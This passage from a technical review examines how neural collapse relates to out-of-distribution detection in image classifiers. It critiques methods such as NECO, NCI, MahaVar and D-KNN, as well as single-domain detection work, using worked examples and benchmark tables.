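$$\frac{\mu_c\cdot\mu_{\text{novel}}}{\|\mu_c\|\,\|\mu_{\text{novel}}\|}\;\to\;0\quad\text{for every class } c .$$

"NECO: Neural Collapse Based Out-of-Distribution Detection" defines NC5 as the tendency of the mean feature vector of novel inputs to become orthogonal to the mean of each training class. Its measure of NC5 is the absolute value of the cosine between the two means, averaged over the classes. The paper reports this measure at regular intervals during training for a ResNet-18 trained for 350 epochs and a ViT-B trained for 6,000 steps, both on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and house numbers as the novel inputs. The measure fell to low values in both networks,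 and much lower in the ViT.

The ResNet may have been at a disadvantage because its features cannot be negative. A cosine of zero would therefore require the novel images to activate none of the features that the familiar classes use. A ViT's features can take either sign, so positive and negative products can cancel to zero.

Low values are also less remarkable than they seem, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. Two random vectors with 768 coordinates, the size of a ViT-B's feature vectors, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. When Ben Ammar and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B on ImageNet, the measure started at 0.2 or below for every novel dataset and fell only slightly. They suggest that pretraining had already brought the network close to collapse.

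The more serious limitation is that NC5 describes an average. Suppose a third of the novel inputs in the three-class example have the features $(1, 0, 0.1)$, just above the mean of class 1, and another third each lie just above the means of classes 2 and 3 in the same way. Their average is $(0, 0, 0.1)$, which is perpendicular to all three class means. NC5 therefore holds exactly, even though each of these inputs is almost indistinguishable from a training example.

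### The NECO score and its theorem

NECO measures how much of a feature vector lies in the directions that the training features mainly use. Principal component analysis finds these directions by ranking perpendicular axes according to how much the training features vary along them. If $P$ projects onto the first $k$ axes, the score is

$$\text{NECO}(x)=\frac{\|P\,h(x)\|}{\|h(x)\|} .$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the subspace spanned by those axes. It is 1 for a vector inside the subspace and 0 for one perpendicular to it. *EPA* (2024), short for entropy-enhanced principal angle, uses the same angle and adds an entropy term.

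Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that if a network satisfies NC1, NC2 and NC5, then for some $k$ the average novel feature vector has a score of zero, while in-distribution inputs have nonzero scores. Under NC1 and NC2, the leading axes lie in the span of the class means. Under NC5, the average novel vector is perpendicular to that span, so its projection onto those axes is zero.

The published proof also uses a lemma, false in general, that perpendicular vectors remain perpendicular after projection onto the leading axes. The vectors $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$ are perpendicular, but both project to $(1,0,0)$ in the plane of the three-class example. The argument about the average novel vector works without the lemma.

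However, the theorem assumes the property a detector needs, and only for the average novel vector. In the example above, that average scores 0, but each novel input scores 0.995. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that a zero score for the average doesn't imply a zero score for each input, and they add the hypothesis that novel inputs form their own cluster, perpendicular to the simplex.

They offer two kinds of evidence for this hypothesis. When they treated a novel dataset as one extra class, the NC2 measure for angles levelled off below 0.10. This measure again uses only the dataset's average. They also plotted ViT features along the first two principal axes, and the novel images fell around the origin while the CIFAR-10 classes formed separate clusters. These plots show individual images, but only along two of the nine directions that the ten class means span, so an image near the origin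 could still lie far out along the other seven.

### NECO's results

For their main results, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the maximum logit. They give two reasons: the features of a transformer need calibrating, and a ViT-B has too few feature dimensions to form a complete simplex for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The next table separates the two factors. It shows the average FPR95 for networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, over five novel datasets:

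| Network | Maximum logit alone | NECO ratio alone | Product | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 33.13% | 33.77% | 27.51% | 29.46% |
| SwinV2 | 67.18% | 62.38% | 59.19% | 66.66% |
| DeiT-B | 67.52% | 88.76% | 63.90% | 67.52% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.15% | 84.83% | 71.36% | 70.86% |

The runner-up was ViM on the ViT-B and the maximum softmax probability on SwinV2. ViM combines the logits with the length of the part of the feature vector outside the main directions. By AUROC, NECO was first on the ViT-B (94.05%, against 93.56% for ViM) but third on SwinV2.

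The product of the ratio and the maximum logit outperformed either one alone on all four networks, so the ratio adds information that the maximum logit lacks. The ratio alone was slightly worse than the maximum logit on the ViT-B and far worse on DeiT-B, a transformer trained partly to imitate another network. Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that this training hinders collapse. Even the product reached an AUROC of only 77.44% on DeiT-B, compared with 81.57% for the Mahalanobis score.

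On CIFAR-10, NECO was the best method for both the ResNet-18 and the ViT. But with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it did much better on far novel images than on near ones. Its AUROC was 88.57% for house numbers, compared with 77.24% for the maximum logit, but only 70.26% for CIFAR-10 images, compared with 75.44% for the maximum logit. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no classes in common, although Ben Ammar and colleagues explain the second result by saying that CIFAR-100 contains all the CIFAR-10 labels. Some of the classes are very similar, however, such as the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 and the larger trucks in CIFAR-10. Novel images that resemble a known class probably activate its features and end up inside the subspace.

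A ViT-B trained on CIFAR-10 without pretraining had an accuracy of only 72.07% but detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 95.96%. The ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 95.46% but an AUROC of only 86.61%. This result is hard to explain. If other researchers can reproduce it, it would be a striking exception to the usual link between accuracy and detection.

The way $k$ was chosen makes all these results look better than an engineer could expect in practice. For each combination of network, training data and novel data, Ben Ammar and colleagues picked the value with the lowest FPR95, which requires labelled examples of the novel data. They report that performance is fairly stable once $k$ is large enough, and recommend keeping enough axes to explain at least 90% of the variance in the training features.

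The numbers of axes chosen for the CIFAR networks also cast doubt on the link with collapse. A fully collapsed CIFAR-10 network would need nine axes, but the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did best with 130 of 512 when detecting CIFAR-100 images and 250 when detecting house numbers. The network trained on CIFAR-100, whose class subspace has only 99 dimensions, did best with 470 when detecting house numbers. With so many axes, the score measures how much of a feature vector lies in directions that the training features hardly use, rather than how much lies outside the simplex.

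### NCI: features along the weight vectors

Liu and Qin use the last layer's weights instead of principal axes. Their method, NCI (Neural Collapse Inspired detector), starts from a theorem about where the training features end up. For a training example of class $c$,

$$h-\mu_G\;\to\;\lambda\,w_c,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|}{\|w_c\|} .$$

The proof needs only NC1 and NC3. The trace of $S_W$ is the average squared distance between training examples and their class means. With a fixed number of examples, this average can vanish only if every distance does, so NC1 implies $h\to\mu_c$. By the triangle inequality,

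$$\left\|\frac{h-\mu_G}{\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|}-\frac{w_c}{\|w_c\|}\right\|\;\le\;\frac{\|h-\mu_c\|}{\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|}+\left\|\frac{\mu_c-\mu_G}{\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|}-\frac{w_c}{\|w_c\|}\right\| .$$

The first term on the right vanishes by NC1, as long as the class means do not shrink towards the global mean. The second vanishes by NC3. Multiplying through by $\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|$ gives the theorem.

Like NC1 and NC3, the theorem covers only training examples. Liu and Qin therefore hypothesize that familiar test inputs also move towards the weight vectors, and that novel inputs do so less. They checked this on a ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-10, using images of house numbers as the novel inputs. Familiar test images had a higher average cosine with the weight vector of their predicted class than the house numbers did. By epoch 50, NCI already had an AUROC of 94.44% on the house numbers, compared with 91.27%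 for the softmax probability.

The score has an angle term and a norm term. If $c$ is the predicted class,

$$s(x)=\frac{(h-\mu_G)\cdot w_c}{\|h-\mu_G\|}+\alpha\,\|h\|_1 ,$$

where $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. The first term equals the cosine between the centred features and $w_c$, multiplied by $\|w_c\|$. An input can therefore deviate further from a long weight vector than from a short one and still be accepted. Liu and Qin avoid ordinary distance because it would require an estimate of $\lambda$, which is unreliable in a network that stopped training before it collapsed.

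The second term is included because novel inputs often have shorter feature vectors. Its weight $\alpha$ is chosen from four powers of ten, using images of random noise as stand-ins for novel inputs. Choosing $\alpha$ this way requires no examples from the novel datasets, unlike the choice of $k$ in NECO.

NCI had the third-highest reported average AUROC of 14 methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 (90.46%, against 92.18% for the nearest-neighbour score). It was also third on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 (88.56%, against 90.28% for SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy). No other method was in the top three on both datasets. NCI also had the highest average across the two datasets, at 89.51%, against 88.16% for ViM.

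On the ResNet-50, most of the advantage came from the norm. The angle term alone had an AUROC of 84.41%, close to the energy score's 84.04%, and adding the norm raised it by more than four points. On CIFAR-10 the norm made no difference. Liu and Qin attribute the difference between the networks to looser clusters in the ImageNet network, and note that neither network had fully collapsed. But adding the same norm term to the nearest-neighbour score raised its AUROC on ImageNet from 82.43% to 86.37%, almost as large a gain, so the norm's benefit does not depend on measuring angles to the weight vectors.

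NCI is also fast, because it needs only one inner product and two norms once the network has computed the features. On ImageNet, it took 6.84 milliseconds per image, including the time to run the network, compared with 6.85 for the softmax probability and 9.55 for NECO.

Liu and Qin's results for NECO are less favourable than those in the NECO paper. With their ResNet-18, NECO's AUROC for CIFAR-100 images was 85.50%, below the 87.19% of the softmax probability. In the NECO paper, NECO scored 86.61% and the softmax probability 85.07%. The networks differ, and Liu and Qin may also have chosen $k$ differently. Either difference could explain the reversed order.

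### Scoring inputs A and B

Inputs A and B from the three-class example show what these scores can and cannot detect. The weights are $w_c=5\mu_c$ as before, and $\alpha=0.01$. The last row is a familiar test image of class 1 whose features have not collapsed onto the class mean.

| Input | Features | NECO ratio | Ratio × maximum logit | Cosine with predicted class | NCI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
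| Training example | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 5.01 |
| A | (0.05, 0.05, 0.6) | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| B | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 1.00 | 4.50 | 0.99 | 4.98 |
| Familiar test image | (0.8, 0.3, 0) | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.94 | 4.69 |

Both methods detect A but not B. The NECO ratio cannot distinguish B from a training example because B lies entirely inside the class subspace. The other scores rank B as more familiar than the real test image, so any threshold that accepts the test image also accepts B.

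### MahaVar: distances to every class

The Mahalanobis score uses only the distance to the nearest class mean, but Kim and Yoon noticed that the other distances are also informative. When they sorted an input's Mahalanobis distances to all the class means, familiar inputs typically had one small distance followed by many large, similar ones. For novel inputs, the smallest distance stood out less, so the distances varied less from class to class.

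Their score, MahaVar, rewards this variation:

$$s(x)=-\min_c d_c(x)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[d_c(x)\big] .$$

Here $d_c(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class $c$, computed from L2-normalized features as in Müller and Hein's method, and $\mathrm{Var}_c$ is the variance over the classes.

Kim and Yoon analyse a simpler version that uses ordinary squared distance. Suppose the class means form a simplex around the origin and have length $R$, and let $\hat h$ be the feature vector after centring and division by its length. The squared distance to class $c$ is

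$$\|\hat h-\mu_c\|^2=1+R^2-2\,\hat h\cdot\mu_c .$$

Only the last term differs between classes. For a simplex, the sum of $(\hat h\cdot\mu_c)^2$ over the classes is proportional to the squared length of the part of $\hat h$ inside the class subspace. This gives

$$\mathrm{Var}_c\,\|\hat h-\mu_c\|^2=\frac{4R^2}{C-1}\,\|P\hat h\|^2 ,$$

where $P$ now projects onto the class subspace. In this idealized setting, then, the variance is the square of NECO's ratio times a constant.

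The variance term therefore misses the same kind of novel input as NECO. In the three-class example, it is 2 for a training example, 0.03 for A and 2 for B. Kim and Yoon prove that if all familiar inputs lie in the class subspace, their variance is at least as high as that of any novel input. The two are equal exactly when the novel input also lies in that subspace, as B does. The nearest-class distance also fails to detect B, because B is very close to class 1.

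Real networks satisfy the assumption only loosely. Kim and Yoon compared familiar and novel inputs in 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many feature dimensions as classes. In all 22, the features of familiar inputs had a larger average share of their squared length in the class subspace. Like NC5, this result concerns averages, but it averages scores computed separately for each input, so features pointing in opposite directions cannot cancel out.

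Kim and Yoon also tested NCI and other methods with the same networks and novel datasets. The average AUROCs were:

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet | ViT-B, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max. softmax probability | 89.94% | 78.71% | 81.61% | 79.61% | 81.04% |
| Nearest neighbour | 91.81% | 78.35% | 80.46% | 85.83% | 83.79% |
| SCALE | 86.61% | 81.43% | 90.42% | 63.57% | 68.64% |
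| NCI, with norm | 90.38% | 81.38% | 88.17% | 84.44% | 82.91% |
| Mahalanobis, normalized features | 90.80% | 82.75% | 87.05% | 88.29% | 87.90% |
| MahaVar | 91.12% | 83.80% | 88.24% | 89.49% | 88.20% |

MahaVar improved on the normalized Mahalanobis score in every column, but most of its performance comes from that score. On ImageNet, averaged over the three networks, adding the variance term raised the AUROC from 87.75% to 88.64%, while the variance alone reached only 59.91%. Adding the term also made some cases much worse. When the CIFAR-10 network was tested on house numbers, for example, FPR95 rose from 60.15% to 83.94%.

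The gain on ImageNet was 1.19 points for the ResNet-50, 1.20 for the Swin-B and 0.30 for the ViT-B. Kim and Yoon attribute the small gain on the ViT-B to its incomplete simplex. This explanation is sensible given the geometry, but three networks that also differ in architecture are not enough to confirm it.

The analysis that motivated MahaVar requires features centred on the global mean, but centring reduced MahaVar's AUROC on the ResNet-50 from 88.24% to 85.31%, and the normalized Mahalanobis score's from 87.05% to 78.70%. It made almost no difference on the two transformers. Kim and Yoon suspect that centring hurts the ResNet because its features are non-negative, which puts the global mean far from the origin. They leave centring out of the method.

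The published results also depend on $\alpha$, which Kim and Yoon chose using real novel images, from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR networks and OpenImage-O for the ImageNet ones. The tests include different images from the same two datasets. Kim and Yoon concede that such images are rarely available in practice. They also tried dividing the variance by the nearest distance, which removes $\alpha$. On the ResNet-50, this worked slightly better than the tuned score, with an AUROC of 88.40%.

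### The argument that collapse hides simple inputs

NECO, NCI and MahaVar are designed to benefit from collapse. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, argue that collapse also creates a blind spot. They point out that detectors based on feature distances can tell apart similar kinds of object but sometimes fail to detect handwritten digits or sensor noise, which look nothing like the training images. They call this the simplicity paradox.

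Their explanation is that collapse concentrates the variance of the features in a few principal directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis and the first $k$ axes are the principal ones, they measure the concentration as

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i} .$$

In a wide ResNet, $\rho$ was 28 for CIFAR-10 and 490 for CIFAR-100, so the principal directions contained about 97% and 99.8% of the variance. Peng and colleagues argue that these directions dominate the distance between feature vectors. A novel input that differs from familiar ones only in the residual directions looks almost the same as a familiar one.

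This argument does not distinguish variance between classes from variance within them. In a collapsed network, most of the variance in the principal directions is between classes. The nearest-neighbour score compares an input with the closest training examples, which usually belong to a single class, so the distance between classes hardly affects it. For example, the novel input $(1, 0, 0.1)$ lies 0.1 from the mean of class 1. It stands out if familiar test images lie 0.02 from their class means, however far apart the classes are, but not if they lie 0.3 away within the plane. The spread of familiar test images within their classes hides the novel input, and collapse on test data would reduce that spread.

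The proposed remedy, D-KNN, can help in either case. It splits each normalized feature vector into a principal and a residual part and computes a nearest-neighbour distance for each. It then standardizes each distance using the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the same distance among training examples, and averages the two:

$$S(x)=\frac12\cdot\frac{s_{\text{prin}}(x)-m_{\text{prin}}}{\sigma_{\text{prin}}}+\frac12\cdot\frac{s_{\text{res}}(x)-m_{\text{res}}}{\sigma_{\text{res}}} .$$

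Here a higher score means a more novel input. If the residual distances of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of only 0.01, a deviation of 0.1 counts as ten standard deviations instead of being masked by larger differences in the plane. Input B has no residual part, so D-KNN's residual distance can't show that it is novel.

Peng and colleagues also prove that the detection error goes to zero as the network collapses. They assume that the average scores of novel and familiar inputs stay a fixed distance apart while the spread of the familiar scores shrinks to zero. Under those assumptions, the ordinary nearest-neighbour score would work too, because subtracting one constant and dividing by another does not change the order of the inputs. The theorem therefore does not explain why splitting the features helps.

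### How well the remedy works

For a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, D-KNN had an FPR95 of 2.3% on handwritten digits, compared with 31.3% for the ordinary nearest-neighbour score. Over seven novel datasets, D-KNN reduced the average FPR95 from 36.8% to 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average from 30.3% to 17.5%.

Some detectors do not share that score's blind spot. On the same digits and the same CIFAR-100 network, energy and the maximum logit both had an FPR95 of 0.01%. The Mahalanobis score rescales each direction by its training variance but still accepted all the digits, so this rescaling alone is not a reliable fix.

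Peng and colleagues report that D-KNN raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 images with added Gaussian noise to 94.9%, from 79.7% with the maximum softmax probability. The ordinary nearest-neighbour score reached 93.4%, so splitting the features added only 1.5 points. The noisy images also show familiar classes, so by the OpenOOD benchmark's standard, a detector should accept them. Whether flagging them is an improvement depends on whether the detector is meant to monitor the camera or to recognize new kinds of object.

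On ImageNet, D-KNN reduced average FPR95 only slightly, from 57.1% to 54.6%. ReAct, an older method that caps unusually large features before computing the energy, did slightly better at 53.6%. D-KNN also made detection worse on two of the seven datasets. On ImageNet-O, a set of images selected to fool detectors, FPR95 rose from 64.9% to 74.5%.

Peng and colleagues never vary the amount of collapse within one kind of network, and their comparisons between networks do not support their diagnosis. They describe DenseNet-101 as closer to full collapse than ResNet-18, so by their diagnosis it should have the worse blind spot. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on handwritten digits, the nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 1.6% with DenseNet-101 and 83.5% with ResNet-18. D-KNN improved the ResNet-18 result to 54.9% but worsened the DenseNet-101 result to 5.5%.

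A similar conflict appears when they change the loss. They write that supervised contrastive training, which pulls together the features of images with the same label, often causes more collapse than cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the nearest-neighbour score's average FPR95 from 30.3% to 10.9%, and its FPR95 on digits from 24.2% to 6.5%. If contrastive training did make this network more collapsed, the network missed fewer novel inputs despite the added collapse, though the loss may also have improved the features in other ways.

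### What benchmark wins show

A benchmark of this kind compares detection scores on a fixed network. If NECO beats the maximum logit on a ViT-B, it makes better use of that network's features for the novel datasets tested, which is useful to someone choosing a detector for a similar network. But both scores are computed on the same network, with the same degree of collapse, so the comparison cannot show whether more or less collapse would have made detection easier.

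Outperforming other detectors also does not confirm the reasoning behind a score. On the CIFAR networks, NECO worked best with more axes than the class subspace has dimensions. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, most of NCI's advantage came from a norm term that also helps the nearest-neighbour score, and MahaVar did better without the centring that its theory requires. These scores may work because the features of familiar inputs occupy a limited set of directions, which can also be true in networks that are far from collapse.

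Changing the network can affect detection much more than changing the score. Ben Ammar and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection with many more classes. On NINCO, the set of images without any ImageNet objects, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 92.91% and NECO had 93.38%. Kim and Yoon used different ViT-B weights, and their maximum logit reached only 72.39% on NINCO, about 20 points lower. Pretraining on more classes is a likely reason, since it could teach a network to recognize objects that later count as novel, but the image resolution may differ too.

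If NECO works because of collapse, its lead over other scores should grow as a network collapses further. The width experiments described earlier are a rough test of this. In all three architectures where the wide network was more collapsed, the energy score, which was not designed around collapse, improved more than NECO did.

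## Networks trained on a single kind of image

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained on varied photographs. In practice, a classifier may be trained on only one kind of image, such as microscope pictures of colon tissue. It must then detect both new classes within that domain, such as an unknown tissue type, and images from a new domain, such as house numbers. Many detectors are bad at telling house numbers from colon tissue, even though this should be easy.

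Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images of six types of colon tissue and used the maximum softmax probability as the score. FPR95 averaged 53.0% over eight sets of outside images and reached 96.1% on textures. The abstract gives 53% as the figure for handwritten digits, but the correct figure is 38.2%. Both this paper and *Beyond the Class Subspace*, by the same five researchers, follow the OpenOOD convention for FPR95, in which false positives are familiar images flagged as novel.

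### Why labels do not preserve the domain

Training on labels strengthens features that distinguish the classes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a network that labels Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur and ignores his colour. All the colon images show stained tissue under a microscope, so features that identify this setting don't help to predict the tissue type. In varied photographs the setting does help, because blue sky suggests an airplane more than a cat.

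*Beyond the Class Subspace* illustrates the loss with a linear network. Each input is $x = y\,a + s$, where the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$, $a$ is a fixed direction and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The features are $h = Ax$, and training uses weight decay. As long as the variation along $a$ is unrelated to the variation in other directions, only $a$ helps to predict the label, and weight decay removes the rest. For a shift $\delta$ at right angles to $a$, such as a change of domain,

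$$A(x+\delta) - Ax = A\delta = 0 .$$

The shifted input gets the same features as the original, so it lands among the known classes.

### The domain feature collapse theorem

Yang and colleagues state a more general result. Suppose an input consists of two independent parts, the domain features $x_d$ and the class features $x_y$, and the label $y$ depends only on $x_y$. Suppose also that the network computes its features $h$ deterministically, that $h$ keeps all the information in $x$ about $y$, and that training minimizes

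$$I(x;h) - \beta\, I(h;y),$$

where $\beta$ sets the balance between compressing the input and predicting the label. Then $I(x_d;h)=0$, so the features contain no information about the domain features.

The main step of the proof is short. Because $h$ is a function of $x$, $I(x;h)$ equals the entropy $H(h)$. All features that keep the label information have the same $I(h;y)$, which is $H(y)$, so training only has to minimize

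$$H(h) = H(y) + H(h\mid y) .$$

At the minimum, $H(h\mid y)=0$, so the label alone determines the features. Since $x_d$ is independent of the label, it is also independent of the features. This end state is NC1, so the theorem is a special case of the general information-loss argument.

The theorem concerns the features of training images and does not determine where a network maps an image of a house number. If all training images come from one domain, the domain label is constant and has zero mutual information with any features, even those of a network that separates domains perfectly. The theorem also assumes a compression term that ordinary cross-entropy does not contain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice.

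For partial compression, they use Fano's inequality, which links information to the lowest possible error rate. If half the images come from a new domain and a detector misjudges a share $e$ of all images, then

$$I(h;\text{domain}) \ge 1 - H_b(e) \text{ bits},\qquad H_b(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e) .$$

A low error rate therefore proves that the features contain information about the domain. As acknowledged in the paper, the features may still contain this information when the error rate is high, because the detector may be using them badly.

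In their own results, a network trained on kidney tissue had an FPR95 for new domains of 76.6% with the maximum softmax probability but 3.8% with the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score misses 5% of the novel images and wrongly flags 3.8% of the familiar ones, so $e$ is about 4.4%. By Fano's inequality, the features contain at least about 0.74 of the one bit needed to identify the domain. The softmax probability failed even though the features still contained most of the domain information.

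### Counting the lost directions

*Beyond the Class Subspace* measures the loss by the effective rank of the training features,

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\right),$$

where $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal axis. If $k$ axes share the variance equally, the effective rank is $k$. A fully collapsed network with $C$ classes has an effective rank of $C-1$. The three-class example has an effective rank of 2 for both the tight set and the flat loose set, so the measure counts directions and does not show how tight the classes are.

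In the paper's experiments, ResNet-50 networks were fine-tuned on eight datasets, with about a third of the classes held out each time. The effective rank divided by the number of training classes was between 0.86 and 1.15 on six datasets, which the paper calls severe collapse. It was 13 for photographs of waste and 62 for photographs of rocks, which serve as mild controls. One of the six severe cases, a network trained on yoga poses, had lost directions without reaching neural collapse, since 65% of its variance was within classes.

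The paper also gives a theorem that distance scores must fail when features have little length outside the class subspace. The theorem bounds the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the familiar scores would have to shift to match the novel ones. For the nearest-neighbour score, this distance is at most $\varepsilon + 4\tau^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the difference within the subspace and $\tau^2$ limits the average squared length outside it.

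This bound fails in a simple case. If all familiar inputs are at $(1,0,0)$ and all novel ones are at $(1,0,0.1)$, then $\varepsilon=0$ and $\tau=0.1$, so the bound is 0.04, but the nearest-neighbour distances are 0 and 0.1. The error arises because the proof does not distinguish distances from squared distances. A bound proportional to $\tau$ would hold, but even a correct bound would not imply that detection fails, because a threshold between 0 and 0.1 separates these inputs perfectly.

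The measurements also suggest that real novel images often leave the subspace. In 38 of 40 ordinary networks, novel images had a longer component outside it, on average, than familiar images did. Novel images resemble input A more than input B in this respect, which would explain why the Mahalanobis score can work where the logits fail.

### Training with a frozen teacher

To keep more directions in use, *Beyond the Class Subspace* adds a teacher during training. The teacher is DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on varied images without labels, and its weights stay fixed. Its features $u(x)$ contain information about both the class and the setting. The method subtracts their global mean $\mu$ and removes the directions spanned by the teacher's centred class means:

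$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I-P_{\text{cls}})\,(u(x)-\mu) .$$

The remainder describes differences within classes, such as style and lighting. A small extra network, $g$, has to predict it from the student's features, and the full loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\big(1-\cos\angle(g(h(x)),\,u_{\text{dom}}(x))\big),$$

with $\lambda=1$ in the main experiments. The student can only lower the second term by keeping information that the labels don't require. All the training images still come from one domain, so any benefit for other domains is indirect.

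Training requires running the teacher on every image. The method then discards the teacher and the extra network, so the finished classifier takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

The next table shows FPR95 for new domains before and after adding the teacher, averaged over five choices of held-out classes:

| Training images | Effective rank ÷ classes, before | Energy | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
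|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 0.86 | 70.7 → 25.8 | 13.3 → 2.3 | 12.7 → 0.7 |
| Clothing | 0.88 | 15.8 → 53.7 | 14.9 → 8.5 | 6.3 → 2.7 |
| Food | 0.97 | 62.9 → 51.9 | 62.8 → 50.5 | 52.2 → 35.2 |
| Kidney tissue | 1.06 | 79.2 → 61.5 | 31.5 → 17.9 | 3.7 → 0.9 |
| Yoga poses | 1.13 | 34.1 → 35.9 | 33.9 → 28.3 | 30.2 → 31.7 |
| Satellite images | 1.15 | 50.1 → 10.3 | 31.4 → 4.7 | 13.7 → 1.8 |
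| Waste | 13.2 | 35.0 → 33.5 | 31.8 → 29.2 | 14.5 → 17.9 |
| Rocks | 61.6 | 70.6 → 61.3 | 60.4 → 40.4 | 46.5 → 33.9 |

The original rock network was among the worst with all three scores, although it should have been among the best if lost directions were the main cause of failure. With the nearest-neighbour score, FPR95 followed classification error much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight datasets. The networks for food and rocks were only 52.9% and 66.5% accurate. However, the colon network did badly with the energy score despite being 99.7% accurate, so poor accuracy does not explain its result.

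The teacher improved the average for all eight scores tested. FPR95 fell from 52.7% to 41.7% with energy, from 35.0% to 22.7% with the nearest-neighbour score, and from 44.8% to 28.1% with NCI. The reported drop for the Mahalanobis score, from 25.6% to 13.9%, is doubtful because the paper's results for the individual datasets average 22.5% before and 15.6% after.

More directions did not always improve detection. On yoga poses, the effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0, but detection with energy and the Mahalanobis score got slightly worse. Detection also depends on the strength of the teacher term, $\lambda$. For satellite images, energy had an FPR95 of 21.3% with $\lambda=0.5$, 10.3% with $\lambda=1$ and 23.1% with $\lambda=1.5$.

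Average classification accuracy rose by about 1.4 points, with gains of 7.7 points on rocks and 4.8 on food but a loss of 4.1 on yoga poses. Some of the improvement in detection may therefore come from better learning in general. When the student was itself a DINOv2 network, the average FPR95 with the nearest-neighbour score improved only from 31.9% to 30.0%, perhaps because the teacher provided little new information.

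### Surgical instruments and other medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that the features of novel images can lie among those of known classes. The study tested 24 detectors on three medical networks, one of which identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. When this network processed images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs, many of the features clustered near the "grasper" class. Among images the network classified as "grasper", the average probability for that label was 94.0% for the novel images and 79.1% for the familiar ones.

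On images of bowel polyps and cataract surgery, this network's AUROC was 32.5% with the maximum softmax probability, 37.8% with the nearest-neighbour score and 51.5% with the Mahalanobis score. A version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers reached 98.5%. The earlier layers therefore still contained information that the usual features had lost or the other scores could not use. But this version had an advantage, because its layer weights came from labelled examples of familiar and novel images.

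The failure was not universal. With a network trained on brain scans, the Mahalanobis score perfectly separated heart and abdomen scans from brain scans, while the energy score reached only 69.7%.

The score that combines layers had a different weakness. With a network trained on tissue cells, it easily detected a new cell type when the species, scanner and laboratory also changed, but did much worse when the scanner and laboratory stayed the same. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that its success depends heavily on changes in image style.

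### New domains and new classes

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, introduced a test for detecting new classes within one domain. They hold out some classes of a dataset at random, train on the rest and treat the held-out classes as novel. Because the novel and training images come from the same dataset, differences in style and setting give a detector little help.

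Their theory mirrors the domain feature collapse theorem. A network trained without labels keeps the information its substitute task requires and may discard the information that distinguishes the classes. In their experiments, the nearest-neighbour score on features learned without labels had an AUROC of 52.0% for new facial expressions and 52.5% for new car models. The maximum softmax probability of a network trained with labels reached 70.8% and 69.2%, respectively.

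Yang and colleagues use this division of labour in their domain filter. It computes the distance from an image's frozen DINOv2 features to those of the 50th-nearest training image, and flags the image if that distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of training images fall below. An ordinary detector, using the trained classifier, then checks the remaining images for new classes. The filter must run DINOv2 on every test image and will wrongly flag about 1% of familiar ones.

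Averaged over ten datasets, the filter reduced the nearest-neighbour score's FPR95 from 25.8% to 2.5% for new domains, but only from 64.4% to 64.3% for new classes. The filter also worked poorly for rocks, where FPR95 was still 52.5%, because unusual training images, such as a marble countertop, pushed the threshold too high. Lowering the pass rate from 99% to 98% reduced the FPR95 for rocks to 27.9%.

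The frozen teacher in *Beyond the Class Subspace* shows the same contrast. With the Mahalanobis score, its features had an average FPR95 of 1.1% for new domains and 81.2% for new classes. Training with the teacher slightly lowered the FPR95 for new classes, from 73.9% to 67.5% with the energy score and from 70.3% to 68.4% with the nearest-neighbour score. Detectors still wrongly flagged most familiar images at the FPR95 threshold, and the paper describes the problem as largely unsolved.

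### Comparison with varied photographs

On average, single-domain networks perform better than the worst examples suggest. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on far novel images, *OODD* (2025) reports an FPR95 of 38.4% with energy and 34.1% with the nearest-neighbour score. The corresponding averages for new domains in *Beyond the Class Subspace* were 52.7% and 35.0%. However, ImageNet's far sets are largely ordinary colour photographs, whereas a tissue classifier has to reject digits and street scenes, which ought to be easier.

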